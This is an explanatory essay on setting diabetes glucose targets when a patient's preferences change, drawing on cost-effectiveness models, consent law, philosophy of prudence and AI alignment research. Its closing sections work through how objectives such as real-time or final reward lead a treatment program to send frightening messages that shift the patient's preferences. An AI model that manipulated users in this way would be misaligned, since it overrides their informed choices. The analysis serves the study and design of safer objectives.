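The assumed 15% fall in coronary events is generous, as Vijan and colleagues acknowledge. *Polypharmacy in the Aging Patient* (Lipska, Krumholz and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the large trials and concluded that intensive glucose control does not reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in older adults for at least ten years. Intensive control immediately raises the risk of severe hypoglycaemia 1.5- to 3-fold. The trials included very few people over 80, so the evidence is weakest for the patients whose benefits and harms are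 most closely balanced.

If treatment benefited the heart less, every break-even burden would fall, but the effect on conflict between the views would depend on age. At 75, the tie at a burden of 0.01 would become a loss, so all three of Joan's views would oppose treatment and no longer conflict. At 45, the views could start to conflict, because the gain of 0.52 at a burden of 0.025 might disappear. Poor health also lowers the gain, and the figures apply to people in fairly good health for their age. Joan has heart failure at 75, so she would probably gain less than the table suggests.

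### The Scottish model

*A Type 2 Diabetes Policy Model That Predicts Remaining Life Expectancy* (Wei, Haghpanahan and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 269,759 people in Scotland who developed type 2 diabetes between 2004 and 2020 to estimate how HbA1c around diagnosis related to death and complications. The model gives the QALYs gained from a one-point fall in HbA1c by age, sex and how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. It leaves out treatment burden, so the clinic has to subtract that itself.

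A woman diagnosed at 60 in the middle fifth for deprivation has 23.2 years left and gains 0.53 QALYs before treatment burden is counted. A burden of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 × 23.2 = 0.23, leaving a net gain of 0.30. A burden of 0.025 subtracts 0.58, leaving a net loss of 0.05. The recommendation therefore reverses only if her present view (0.025) is given a weight of at least about 86%.

The two models give different results for older patients. Vijan and colleagues found a lifetime gain of 0.104 QALYs at age 75 with a burden of 0.001. The Scottish figures for women in the middle fifth are 0.44 at age 70 and 0.32 at 80, three or four times as large. Wei and colleagues found that each 10 mmol/mol rise in HbA1c (about 0.9 points) was associated with an 8–11% higher risk of death. They assume in their model that lowering HbA1c would remove this extra risk, which would quickly benefit older people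 because they are more likely to die soon.

The link between high HbA1c and earlier death may not be causal, since people with high HbA1c may differ in other ways that shorten their lives. The same analysis also linked higher blood pressure to a lower risk of death. Wei and colleagues attribute this to unmeasured differences between patients, and would replace the figure with one from randomised trials before evaluating a blood-pressure treatment. The same caution applies to HbA1c, especially as the trial evidence that Vijan and colleagues relied on showed fewer non-fatal coronary events but no fewer deaths. For patients over 70, Vijan and colleagues' smaller estimates of the gains are probably more accurate.

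### How much later years count

Vijan and colleagues gave a year of health in the distant future the same weight as a year of health now. Health economists usually discount later years. At the 3.5% annual rate that Wei and colleagues use for their discounted results, a year of health twenty years from now counts for 1 / 1.035²⁰, or about half, of a year of health now.

Discounting reduces the benefit more than the burden, because the burden starts at once and most of the benefit comes late. For the woman of 60, it cuts the gain from 0.53 to 0.23 QALYs. It also cuts her total remaining QALYs from 18.5 to 12.1, and reducing the burden in the same proportion brings it to 0.15 QALYs on the past and projected views and 0.38 on the present one. The net result is now a gain of 0.08 on the past and projected views and a loss of 0.15 on the present one. The weight on the present view needed to reverse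 the recommendation therefore falls from 86% to 34%.

The same calculation for women of other ages in the middle fifth gives:

| Age at diagnosis | Gain, later years counted in full | Reversing weight | Gain, discounted at 3.5% | Reversing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 54% | 0.19 | 2% |
| 60 | 0.53 | 86% | 0.23 | 34% |
| 70 | 0.44 | Never reached | 0.25 | 81% |
| 80 | 0.32 | Never reached | 0.22 | Never reached |

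Discounting can reverse the answer even when the clinic uses only the present view. A man diagnosed at 60 in the middle fifth gains 0.68 QALYs, or 0.15 after subtracting a treatment burden of 0.025 a year for 21.1 years. Discounting reduces the gain to 0.31 and the burden to 0.36, so he has a net loss of 0.05, even though his body, the drug and his dislike of treatment are unchanged.

The 3.5% discount rate is a convention for comparing uses of public money, and Joan has no reason to share it. How much she cares about her eyesight at 80 compared with her sleep this year is a preference, and like her other preferences it can change. At 45, with her father's amputation in mind, she may have given later years almost full weight, and at 60 she may give them much less. The clinic then also has to choose between her past, present and projected discount rates.

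The calculation also has to avoid counting the same change twice. If Joan asks for 8%, the change belongs in the discount rate if old age has come to matter less to her, or in the burden if the alarms and arithmetic wear her out more than they used to. A clinic that adjusted both in response to one complaint would exaggerate the case for less treatment.

### Newer drugs

In both models, the benefit comes from lowering HbA1c. That fits insulin reasonably well, but not the newer drugs that protect the heart and kidneys. *Age and sex differences in efficacy of treatments for type 2 diabetes* (Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues, 2025) combined 601 trials and found that SGLT-2 inhibitors lower HbA1c by about a quarter of a point less at 75 than at 45. Yet the drugs protected older people's hearts more, cutting the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 16% in women of 75, compared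 with 9% in women of 65. A program that judged the drugs by HbA1c would rate them as less useful to Joan as she aged.

The evidence on GLP-1 agonists in older people is less consistent. Hanlon and colleagues found no clear protection at age 75, though they warn that single trials strongly influenced the result. A meta-analysis described in *Individualized treatment of diabetes mellitus in older adults* found 14% fewer such events in people aged 65 and over.

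NICE's model includes these direct effects on the heart and kidneys. For people with obesity and a high risk of cardiovascular disease, whose average age was 65, it gives the following changes in QALYs when a drug is added to metformin, discounted at 3.5%:

| Added drug | Change in QALYs |
|---|---|
| Semaglutide tablets (a GLP-1 agonist) | +0.44 |
| SGLT-2 inhibitor | +0.28 |
| Insulin | −0.07 |

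These patients have perhaps ten or eleven discounted years left. Over that time, a burden of 0.01, ten times the usual figure for taking a pill, would subtract about 0.1 QALYs. An SGLT-2 inhibitor would still be well worth taking. Joan's present burden of 0.025 comes from insulin, alarms and counting carbohydrates, so the clinic should not apply it to a tablet.

Insulin comes out worse than metformin alone even though NICE ignores the burden of injecting. But the average HbA1c in this group was only about 7.5%, so the result doesn't justify withholding insulin from someone whose glucose would otherwise rise far higher.

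The patient's risk affects how much the choice of newer drugs depends on preference. *Cardiovascular, kidney related, and weight loss effects of therapeutics for type 2 diabetes* (Agarwal, Mustafa and colleagues), a guideline from an international panel, strongly recommends an SGLT-2 inhibitor or GLP-1 agonist for people with heart failure. It weakly recommends one for people at moderate risk and weakly recommends against one for people at lower risk. Under its grading system, nearly all well-informed patients would follow a strong recommendation, but many would not follow a weak one. Joan's preferences about these drugs therefore matter more at 60, when she has no complications, than at 75, when she has heart failure.

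The clinic should do the calculation separately for each treatment, because Joan's past, present and projected views may all favour a protective tablet but differ on the insulin that keeps her at 7% instead of 8%. For the insulin, estimates for a woman of about her age put the weight that would reverse the decision anywhere from 16% to 86%, so the clinic has to decide how much her present view should count.

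## Choosing between past, present and projected preferences

At 60, Joan agreed to try the strict HbA1c target of 7% for longer because her doctor expected her to stop minding the pump within a few years. At 65, she still minds it and again asks for a target of 8%. She has no complications and understands that a higher HbA1c may harm her eyes and kidneys. The doctor now thinks she will find 7% worth the trouble at 70, when she has retired and has more time for it. Her past and projected preferences therefore favour 7%, while her present preference favours 8%. The clinic needs to justify the weight it gives to each.

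Medicine already has a firm rule, consent, for deciding whose wishes count. Consent settles only part of the clinic's question, though people often think it settles all of it.

### What consent settles

Joan has decision-making capacity, meaning she can understand, weigh and communicate this decision. In most legal systems, with few exceptions, doctors may not treat such a patient without her consent, and she may refuse even a treatment that would clearly do her good. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 also forbids judging a person incapable merely because she makes an unwise decision.

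Consent must also be informed. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled in favour of Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not warned her that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, a known risk for diabetic mothers. The court held that doctors must tell patients about the risks that matter to them and about reasonable alternatives.

The rule protects refusals better than requests. Joan's wish for 8% is in effect a refusal, because she is declining the extra insulin and effort that 7% requires. If she asked for 5.5%, which would cause many episodes of low blood sugar, her doctor could decline to help.

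Joan's insulin pump makes a dosing decision every few minutes under consent she gave years ago and can withdraw at any time. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, argue that a single act of consent cannot cover everything a system does before, during and after a consultation. They drew on 21 clinical, legal and ethical sources to set out requirements for decisions that patients and doctors make with AI. One requirement is that a system may suggest what a patient might care about, but must not replace her own current account while she can give one. Her records and earlier choices reflect earlier circumstances and may miss a change in her values. One researcher coded all the sources, and nobody has yet tested the framework on patients.

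So nobody may keep Joan on the 7% target against her will, whatever she wanted at 45 or may want at 70. (Patients who lack capacity, and patients who ask their doctors in advance to ignore a later change of mind, raise separate problems.) Somebody still has to choose which target the program recommends at her next review, which one a replacement pump starts with, and when the software warns her. Joan can turn down any of these suggestions, but her right to refuse doesn't determine what they should be. To decide that, the clinic needs a view about how her preferences at different ages compare.

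### The case for the present

The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the present-aim theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on what she wants when she acts. The theory has three versions. In the instrumental version, she has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires, whatever they are. In the deliberative version, her reasons depend on what she would want now if she knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. The critical version adds that some desires are irrational and that others may be rationally required.

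The clinic has moved from the instrumental version to the deliberative one by correcting Joan's beliefs, checking her mood and asking her again. She still wants 8%, so both versions support it. The critical version would support 7% only if it were irrational to prefer quiet nights and easy dinners to a modest reduction in risk, a claim that is hard to defend.

Parfit supported the theory by attacking its main rival, the view that each person should do what is best for her own life as a whole. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink, 2010) traces the argument to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for somebody else's. A person who lives for the present can similarly ask why she should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in ten years. If it matters so much who gets a benefit, it seems arbitrary to insist that the timing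 doesn't matter.

Joan at 65 will not bear most of the consequences of her choice. If she loses her sight at 80, she will be living with a decision that she can no longer change and may no longer agree with. Present-aim theory takes some account of this, because Joan at 65 still wants to be able to read at 80, and that present wish counts in full. A patient who cared nothing about her old age would be a harder case. Parfit considered a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may make him suffer fifty years later. He suggested that we should call such great imprudence morally wrong, since we ought not to do to our later selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

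Such a duty would give Joan's doctor a reason to talk to her about her eighties. It would not let the doctor overrule her, because under the consent rule the patient decides, even when she is mistaken about her own good.

### Giving every age equal weight

Sidgwick thought that a person should care equally about all parts of her life. As Brink quotes him, "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He allowed that later benefits may count for less because they are less certain, and that a person may be better placed to enjoy life at one age than at another. Thomas Nagel also defended concern for one's future in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that someone whose future interests give her no reason to act now fails to see the present as just one time among others.

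Brink calls this principle temporal neutrality and defends it by appealing to compensation. If Joan puts up with the pump at 65 and can still see at 80, the person who made the sacrifice also benefits from it, which would not be so if she had made it for her son. A critic might object that Joan at 65 is not compensated, since only Joan at 80 enjoys the eyesight. Brink replies that once we divide a life into parts, there is no obvious place to stop before we reach single moments, which are too short for anyone to act or be compensated in. He compares a person to a nation, whose representatives can act for the whole population although most people take no part in the decision.

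A clinic that accepted temporal neutrality would give a year of broken nights at 65 the same weight as an equally bad year of poor eyesight at 80, after allowing for the chance that Joan will not live that long. It would stop discounting later years, which would strengthen the case for treatment. But if the broken nights added up to more harm than the poor eyesight, the clinic should recommend the looser target instead of 7%.

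The principle concerns when benefits and harms occur. It does not specify what counts as a benefit, and the weight of past preferences depends heavily on that. Sidgwick measured benefit by happiness, and nothing that happens to Joan at 65 can make her happier at 45, so on his view her old wish for strict control has no weight of its own. But if a person's good consists in getting what she wants, her wishes at every age seem to count, including those she has abandoned.

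Giving weight to past preferences looks absurd in some cases. The philosopher Richard Hare imagined starting a doctorate in Greek literature and unexpectedly being offered a job driving trains, his ambition as a small boy. He asked whether that ambition should still count for anything. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, thought it would be strange to base a decision even partly on what one had wanted ten years before. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes both and disagrees with Brandt, for reasons given below.

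*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) proposes a way to take preferences into account while leaving out abandoned wishes. Bykvist considers a person who would prefer to be single if she married and would prefer to be married if she stayed single. She cannot decide by asking which choice she will be glad of, because she will regret either. Bykvist's answer is to count how she feels about a life while she is leading it and to ignore how she would have felt about a life she never led. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, accepts this solution in its broadest form, which is to choose the future self whose life will go better.

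For Joan, the comparison is between how content she would be over the coming years at 7% and at 8%. The dread of amputation that she felt at 45 matters only if she would still feel it. The clinic can't settle this by asking which target she would favour at 70, because she might favour whichever one she had been living with. It has good evidence about one side of the comparison, since Joan has used the pump for about eight years and is unhappy with it. The doctor's prediction that retirement will change this is much weaker evidence, especially as a similar prediction has already failed once.

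Philosophers still disagree about well-being over time. Marina Moreno, a philosopher in Munich, argues in reply to Bykvist's more recent work that there is no single concept of how well a person's life is going at a given time, and that the phrase covers several separate questions. If a clinic asked Joan to rate her well-being, she might therefore answer a different question from the one the clinic meant to ask.

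Nagel also doubted whether neutrality could deal with a change in a person's basic values, as opposed to her tastes. He was unsure that principles she would accept only later gave her any reason to act now. Brink responds that if her later ideals are better, she has reason to follow those. If both sets of ideals are worthwhile, she should look for a way to do reasonably well by both. If she can't find one, he would accept either modest success with each or a fair chance for each, such as a coin toss.

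Both of Joan's aims are worthwhile, but a target of 7.5% may be a poor compromise between them if she would lose some protection and still have the alarms and the arithmetic. She might do better to keep the lower target and change the alarm settings, or switch to a pump that doesn't require her to count carbohydrates.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves, one for each time in her life, and asks how the self who is deciding now should act on behalf of the group. For each possible future, he takes the value of that future to each self who lives in it, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds the results. He then averages over the possible futures according to how likely they are. For a treatment *t*:

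V(t) = Σ P(s | t) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here *s* is a possible future, P is its probability if the patient has the treatment, each U is the value that one of her selves puts on that future, and each α is the weight of that self. The weights add up to 1. P comes only from her present beliefs. Beliefs are meant to be true, so a sensible person's present beliefs already include whatever her earlier ones got right. Values are different, because an earlier wish isn't a less accurate version of a present one.

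Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between police work and conservation work. Police work is worth 3 to her now and conservation work is worth 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and police work would then be worth 10 to her. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same. Suppose she gives her present self a weight of α, her future self a weight of 1 − α, and her past selves no weight. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α), while conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 71%.

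This method scores each option partly by the preferences the patient would later have if she followed it. For Joan, it scores the 7% target partly by how she would value it at 70 after staying on it, and the 8% target partly by how she would value it at 70 after easing off. The earlier calculation used a single projected view for both targets, which is simpler but leaves out the possibility that she eases off and is glad of it.

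#### Putting two ages on one scale

Adding the values together makes sense only if they are all on the same scale, just as temperatures must be in the same unit before they are averaged. A 10 from Joan at 45 may not mean the same as a 10 from Joan at 65. One simple remedy is to give each self's worst outcome a value of 0 and her best a value of 1. Pettigrew rejects this because of cases like Michael, an imaginary man who keeps thinking of more horrifying tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 and raises the value of everything above it, so a lemon ice cream counts as worth more to Michael only because he has imagined something worse. Joan's two frightening lows could distort her values in the same way, if they are worse than anything she had imagined at 45.

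The disutility scale has a related weakness. Using it to compare Joan at 45 with Joan at 65 means assuming that the difference between death and full health matters equally to her at both ages. That may be true, but it is a convention, and the clinic has not measured it.

Pettigrew's own solution is to ask people to compare differences in value. Suppose that at 59 Joan valued life on tablets at 80 and life on the pump at 70. If she judges that the pump's value to her has since fallen by as much as that gap, it is now worth 60 to her. Two such judgements, about different outcomes, are enough to put her values at both ages on one scale. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them. That seems optimistic for a clinic, because patients often change their answers to much simpler questions within a fortnight. The clinic also can't ask Joan's 70-year-old self for a judgement.

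The method's result also depends on how finely the designer describes the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child, and his values will change as he learns what the child is like. If the outcome is simply that he becomes a parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If the outcomes distinguish between an introverted child and an extroverted one, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. A model of Joan's treatment that included only HbA1c and complications would not be detailed enough, because it would leave out her sleep and dinners.

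#### The claim of past selves

Pettigrew thinks past wishes can deserve some weight when earlier selves made sacrifices that benefit the present self. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided she wanted to be a physicist. She has a place at university only because of that earlier work, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what she wanted while she was doing it. He also argues that people in her position can have an obligation to do so.

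This gives Joan's past preference a better claim than Hare's wish to drive trains. She worked at strict control for well over a decade, and she probably owes some of her good health at 65 to it. But she valued an HbA1c of 7% only as a way to keep her feet and her eyesight. If she can protect most of what she was working for at 8%, the looser target largely respects her past wishes too. Clinics should therefore record the purpose of a patient's target along with the number.

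Pettigrew also discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew argues that Bill's present values still count against calling one, because they have not changed and fear is stopping him from acting on them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on her way home. Her new values are her own, and she may call a priest. Joan's request for 8% is much more like Brenda's than Bill's, since she made it at 60 and again at 65 for the same reasons.

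None of this determines specific weights. In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the core of the theory requires only that the weights add up to 1, so it can justify opposite choices. She takes Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity but expects to prefer spending it on himself once he retires. Pettigrew suggests that Fernando may favour his present self because he is psychologically closer to it. Burri replies that the same reasoning would justify a woman with the opposite values in committing her pension to portraits of herself and her pets. The theory can just as easily accommodate other considerations that could reverse the weights, such as which of her values are morally better. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that decision theory can do much better. For a designer, the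 formula is useful mainly because it makes the weights visible, so that other people can question them.

### Doubts about choosing among preferences at all

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't value some experiences in advance. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. A person can't know what parenthood will be like for her, and it may also change what she cares about. If it does, she has no reliable value to put into the formula for her future self. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to find out what the new life is like and who she will become.

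One reply is to use other people's experience. Joan could treat the proportion of patients who come to accept a pump as the chance that she will too. Paul objects that a person who makes a major choice this way is deferring to statistics instead of deciding from her own point of view. The objection is weaker for a glucose target than for parenthood, because Joan can try 8% for some months and return to 7% if she dislikes it. It is stronger for complications such as blindness, because she can't try them out and healthy people may badly misjudge what living with them would be like.

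Other philosophers deny that a person is a series of selves with competing claims. Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in 1989 that a person must think of herself as a single agent to act at all, because she has one body and must settle on one course of action. Joan has one pump, which can run only one target at a time. Most of what she does, including fifteen years of careful eating, also makes sense only as part of something that continues over time. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argued that people become persons partly by understanding their lives as continuing stories.

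These views suggest that the clinic should ask Joan how her request fits with the rest of her life. She might say that she took on strict control because of her father's foot, that she has done what she could about that fear, and that she now wants some evenings to herself. An explanation like this connects her past and present preferences, so the clinic no longer has to weigh them against each other as if they belonged to different people. But some people don't think of their lives as stories, and a patient who can't tell one has the same right to refuse treatment. Even when a patient has a good story, the clinic still has to work out which target to programme.

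In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether an AI system should aim at anyone's preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, and that it is unclear what following a person's preferences would mean once those preferences change. They argue that a system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on. An insulin program's role would be something like that of a good diabetes nurse, who protects patients from severe lows, tells them honestly about risks and accepts an informed refusal.

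This description of the job explains why a program should not respond to every change in a patient's mood. But the people who write the standards will still have to decide what a good nurse suggests to a woman who wanted 7% for years, wants 8% now and may want 7% again. That requires deciding how much weight to give her past, present and projected preferences. A public group would now have to make that decision openly, which is better than leaving it to whoever sets the defaults.

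### What the system should propose

Suppose the doctor accepts Joan's refusal and sets the pump as near to 8% as it will go. A year later she needs a new pump, which arrives set to the manufacturer's usual target. She could ask for a change, but she might easily leave it alone. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a nudge, a way of presenting a choice that makes one option more likely without removing the others. They consider a nudge legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards.

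Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why this test fails when the nudge itself changes what people value. At 70, Joan will approve of a 7% default if it has led her to accept strict control, or of an 8% default if it has led her to enjoy her freedom. In the Dutch trial of check-up schedules, patients tended to end up wanting the schedule they had been randomly assigned. Rosa Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adapted preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another, which suggests that there may be no single verdict on it.

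Approval both before and after the nudge is not enough either. Pettigrew imagines someone who initially values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, she would value them at only 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood both before and after, so she would approve of the nudge each time. But with a weight of ¾ on her present self and ¼ on her future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying childless scores 120. Pettigrew therefore proposes that a nudge is legitimate only if it does well on the person's weighted values, both before and after, using weights she would choose herself.

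So the clinic should ask Joan how much she wants her old age to count rather than pick a figure for her. This gives Joan at 65 a lot of power, because she sets the weights for all her other selves. Pettigrew accepts this. He argues that someone who decides for a group has to give the other members some weight, but doesn't have to adopt the weights they would have chosen. His test also requires approval after the change, which gives Joan at 70 some protection.

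Many patients will never have thought about such weights. For these patients, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence of how the person would set them, because otherwise a powerful institution would be shaping what people want. He is writing about governments, but a manufacturer whose default target reaches thousands of patients has similar power.

On this reasoning, the new pump should start at the target Joan last chose, because she chose it with a good understanding of the risks. A default of 7% would rest on her doctor's forecast, and the forecast might come true only because of the default. If a patient has never expressed a view, the program still needs a starting target. Temporal neutrality is a reasonable guide, since nobody has grounds to assume that she cares less about her later years than her earlier ones. The clinic should mark that target as provisional and ask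 her about it.

Warnings should depend much less on the weights. If an eye examination shows early damage to Joan's retinas, the system should tell her even if she gives her old age very little weight, because her refusal of stricter control is informed only while she knows the harm it is doing. A daily message about blindness would add no information and would serve only to wear her down.

Joan should also be able to find out why the software recommends what it does. Di Palma and colleagues hold that patients need to know about an AI system's influence whenever its output is a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritising an option, and that they should be able to question its objective as well as its result. The word "recommended" next to 7% on the screen could mean that 7% lowers her risk, that it is the company's usual setting, or that a program predicts she will come to prefer it. Di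 Palma and colleagues think such a prediction should prompt a question to the patient. The doctor should therefore record the guess about retirement in Joan's notes and ask her about it once she has retired.

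## Writing the choice into the system's objective

Joan's doctor can start her new pump at the target she last chose and ask her about it again once she has retired. A program that plans treatment years ahead needs a formula for that decision. Its designer writes an objective, a total score that the program maximizes, and has to specify whose preferences to use when scoring each year. If Joan's preferences change during those years, different formulas lead to different treatment. Some formulas also reward the program for changing what she wants, because a patient who is easier to satisfy produces a higher score.

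*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) writes eight objectives in a common notation and compares them on small invented examples. It finds that most can reward influence that the person would object to, and that the others are so cautious that they often lead the system to do nothing.

### Decision processes with changing rewards

Engineers usually describe a planning problem of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

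- the states *s*, such as Joan's health, glucose and current treatment
- the actions *a* that the program can take
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each step

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the planning horizon, which is the number of steps the program looks ahead.

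An ordinary MDP has one reward function, so it assumes that preferences never change. Carroll and colleagues' extension, the dynamic reward MDP, has a reward function for each value of θ (theta), which represents what the person wants at the time. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change Joan's preferences as well as her health.

In this model, θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as values, because the usual methods of learning from people's answers can't separate them. A clinic that didn't check for mistaken beliefs and low mood would therefore record a patient's answers from a bad month as new preferences.

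The same year of treatment can now have several scores. If one policy is best by every reward function that Joan might come to have, the designer doesn't have to choose among those functions. Otherwise, the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, meaning that somebody has to make a value judgement to define "best".

Carroll and colleagues explain that an engineer can't avoid choosing an objective by storing Joan's current preference in the state, next to her weight. Doing so either amounts to scoring each year by that year's preferences, which is one of the eight objectives and a risky one, or leaves the choice open. They also prove that once the designer has picked an objective, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, with the patient's history stored in the state. Standard software can then solve most of these problems, so the hard part is choosing the objective.

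### The eight objectives

In the table, R(t; θ) is the score of year *t* of a plan under preferences θ. Joan's preferences are θ₁ in the first year, θₜ in year *t* and θₙ in the last year. Each sum runs over all the years.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₁) | The program should gain nothing by changing later preferences | Holds her to wishes she has dropped, and can still change her |
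| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | Whoever lives through a year should judge it | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θₙ) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ P(θ in year t without the system) × R(t; θ) | She can change as she would have done anyway | Gives up on helping her change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only plans that leave the course of her preferences as it would have been | Rules out influence altogether | May leave the program almost nothing to do |
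| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the present year only | A program that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | Some influence pays at once, and long-term treatment suffers |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; φ) for one chosen set of preferences φ | Some preferences are the right ones | Somebody has to say which |
| ParetoUD | Σ R(t; θ) no lower than without the system, for every θ | No version of her ends up worse off | Often permits only inaction |

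ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. Among the plans that pass the test in the table, it picks one that cannot be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another.

Initial reward is based on a past preference, and final reward on a projected one. A program that plans ahead with real-time reward also counts preferences that Joan doesn't hold yet and that its own actions may produce, even though real-time reward seems the natural way to serve her present preferences.

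Designers often choose one of these objectives without noticing. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to optimising final reward. A company that first learns what users want and then optimises for it over a long period is using something like initial reward.

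### Joan from 58 to 61

Suppose that a learning program, unlike any product described earlier, chooses strict or relaxed treatment for Joan each year from age 58 to 61. At 58 and 59 she favours control, so a strict year scores 2 and a relaxed year scores 0. At 60 and 61 she favours ease, so a strict year scores −1 and a relaxed year scores 1. When she is 59, the program can also send her alarming messages about blindness and amputation. The messages upset her, which lowers that year's score by 1 whichever preferences are used to score it, and they keep her favouring control at 60 and 61.

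With real-time reward, the best plan without messages is two strict years followed by two relaxed ones. With messages it is strict treatment throughout:

without messages: 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6

with messages: 2 + (2 − 1) + 2 + 2 = 7

The program therefore sends her alarming messages, though nobody told it to frighten patients. It does so because the messages raise the score she gives her best available year from 1 to 2.

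The difference is larger under final reward. Without messages, Joan ends up favouring ease, and the best plan by that standard is four relaxed years, worth 4 points. With messages, she ends up favouring control, and four strict years are worth 8 − 1 = 7 points.

| Objective | Best score without messages | Best score with messages | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 8 | 7 | Four strict years |
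| Real-time | 6 | 7 | Alarms her, four strict years |
| Final | 4 | 7 | Alarms her, four strict years |
| Natural shifts | 6 | 5 | Two strict years, then two relaxed |
| Constrained real-time | 6 | Not allowed | Two strict years, then two relaxed |
| Myopic | 2 for the year she is 59 | 1 for that year | Two strict years, then two relaxed |
| Privileged (control) | 8 | 7 | Four strict years |
| Privileged (ease) | 4 | 3 | Four relaxed years |

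Natural shifts reward does well here because it scores the last two years by ease of treatment, which Joan would have favoured anyway, so the system gains nothing by changing her mind. But nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the system. The designer would have to estimate it from similar patients who don't use the program, and patients differ widely in how their preferences change. The preferences a patient would develop without the system also aren't always worth protecting. If Joan were drifting towards relaxed treatment because she wrongly believed that she was never at risk, this objective would still score her treatment by that mistaken preference.

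The results for real-time and final reward also depend on comparing points between two versions of Joan, and nobody has checked that a point is worth the same to both. Pettigrew faced the same difficulty in putting two ages on one scale. If the points Joan gives when she favours ease counted double, a strict year would score −2 and a relaxed one 2. Real-time reward would then give 8 points without messages and still 7 with them, so the program would not send the messages that frighten her.

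Carroll and colleagues give a starker example. In one frame of mind, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts the person in a second frame of mind, where the scores are 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both, yet a system that maximizes real-time reward would choose influence at every step but the last, because the person scores everything higher in the second frame of mind.

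#### A scare and a fair warning

The numbers would all be the same if the program gave Joan accurate news instead of alarming messages. In this version, an eye examination at 59 finds early damage, the program tells her, the news upsets her by 1 point, and she goes on favouring control. Most people would object to the alarming messages, but would be angry if the program had kept the examination result from her.

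Carroll and colleagues make this argument with two examples. In one, a program exposes a man to conspiracy theories until he wants more of them. In the other, it nudges a tired woman to exercise, and she is later glad it did. The two problems have the same states, actions and scores, so a formula that uses only those must treat them alike. A designer therefore has to specify which messages are acceptable as well as how to score the years. Natural shifts reward would prevent the scare, but the same calculation would also count against telling Joan about her eyes.

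### Plans no worse than the status quo

ParetoUD avoids comparing points between versions of Joan. It requires only that the whole plan score at least as high, under each set of her preferences, as what she would have without the program. In the example, this requirement rules out every change of treatment.

Let *k* be the number of strict years out of four. The two sets of preferences score a plan without messages as follows:

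favouring control: 2k

favouring ease: −k + (4 − k) = 4 − 2k

Each extra strict year raises the control score by 2 points and lowers the ease score by 2. If Joan's existing regimen is strict throughout, replacing one strict year with a relaxed one lowers the control score from 8 to 6, so the plan fails. If her existing regimen is relaxed throughout, adding one strict year lowers the ease score from 4 to 2, so that plan also fails. Messages make every plan worse by both standards. The program must therefore keep whatever number of strict years she would have had anyway, even if that number came from a default that nobody discussed with her.

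The criterion is more useful when a change is an improvement by both standards. Suppose better alarm settings are worth half a point a year by either standard, or 2 points over the four years. If Joan is on strict treatment, she can now have the better alarms and stay strict, which scores 10 for control and −2 for ease, or have them with one relaxed year, which scores 8 for control and 0 for ease. Both plans are better than her old regimen, which scored 8 and −4, and ParetoUD allows either.

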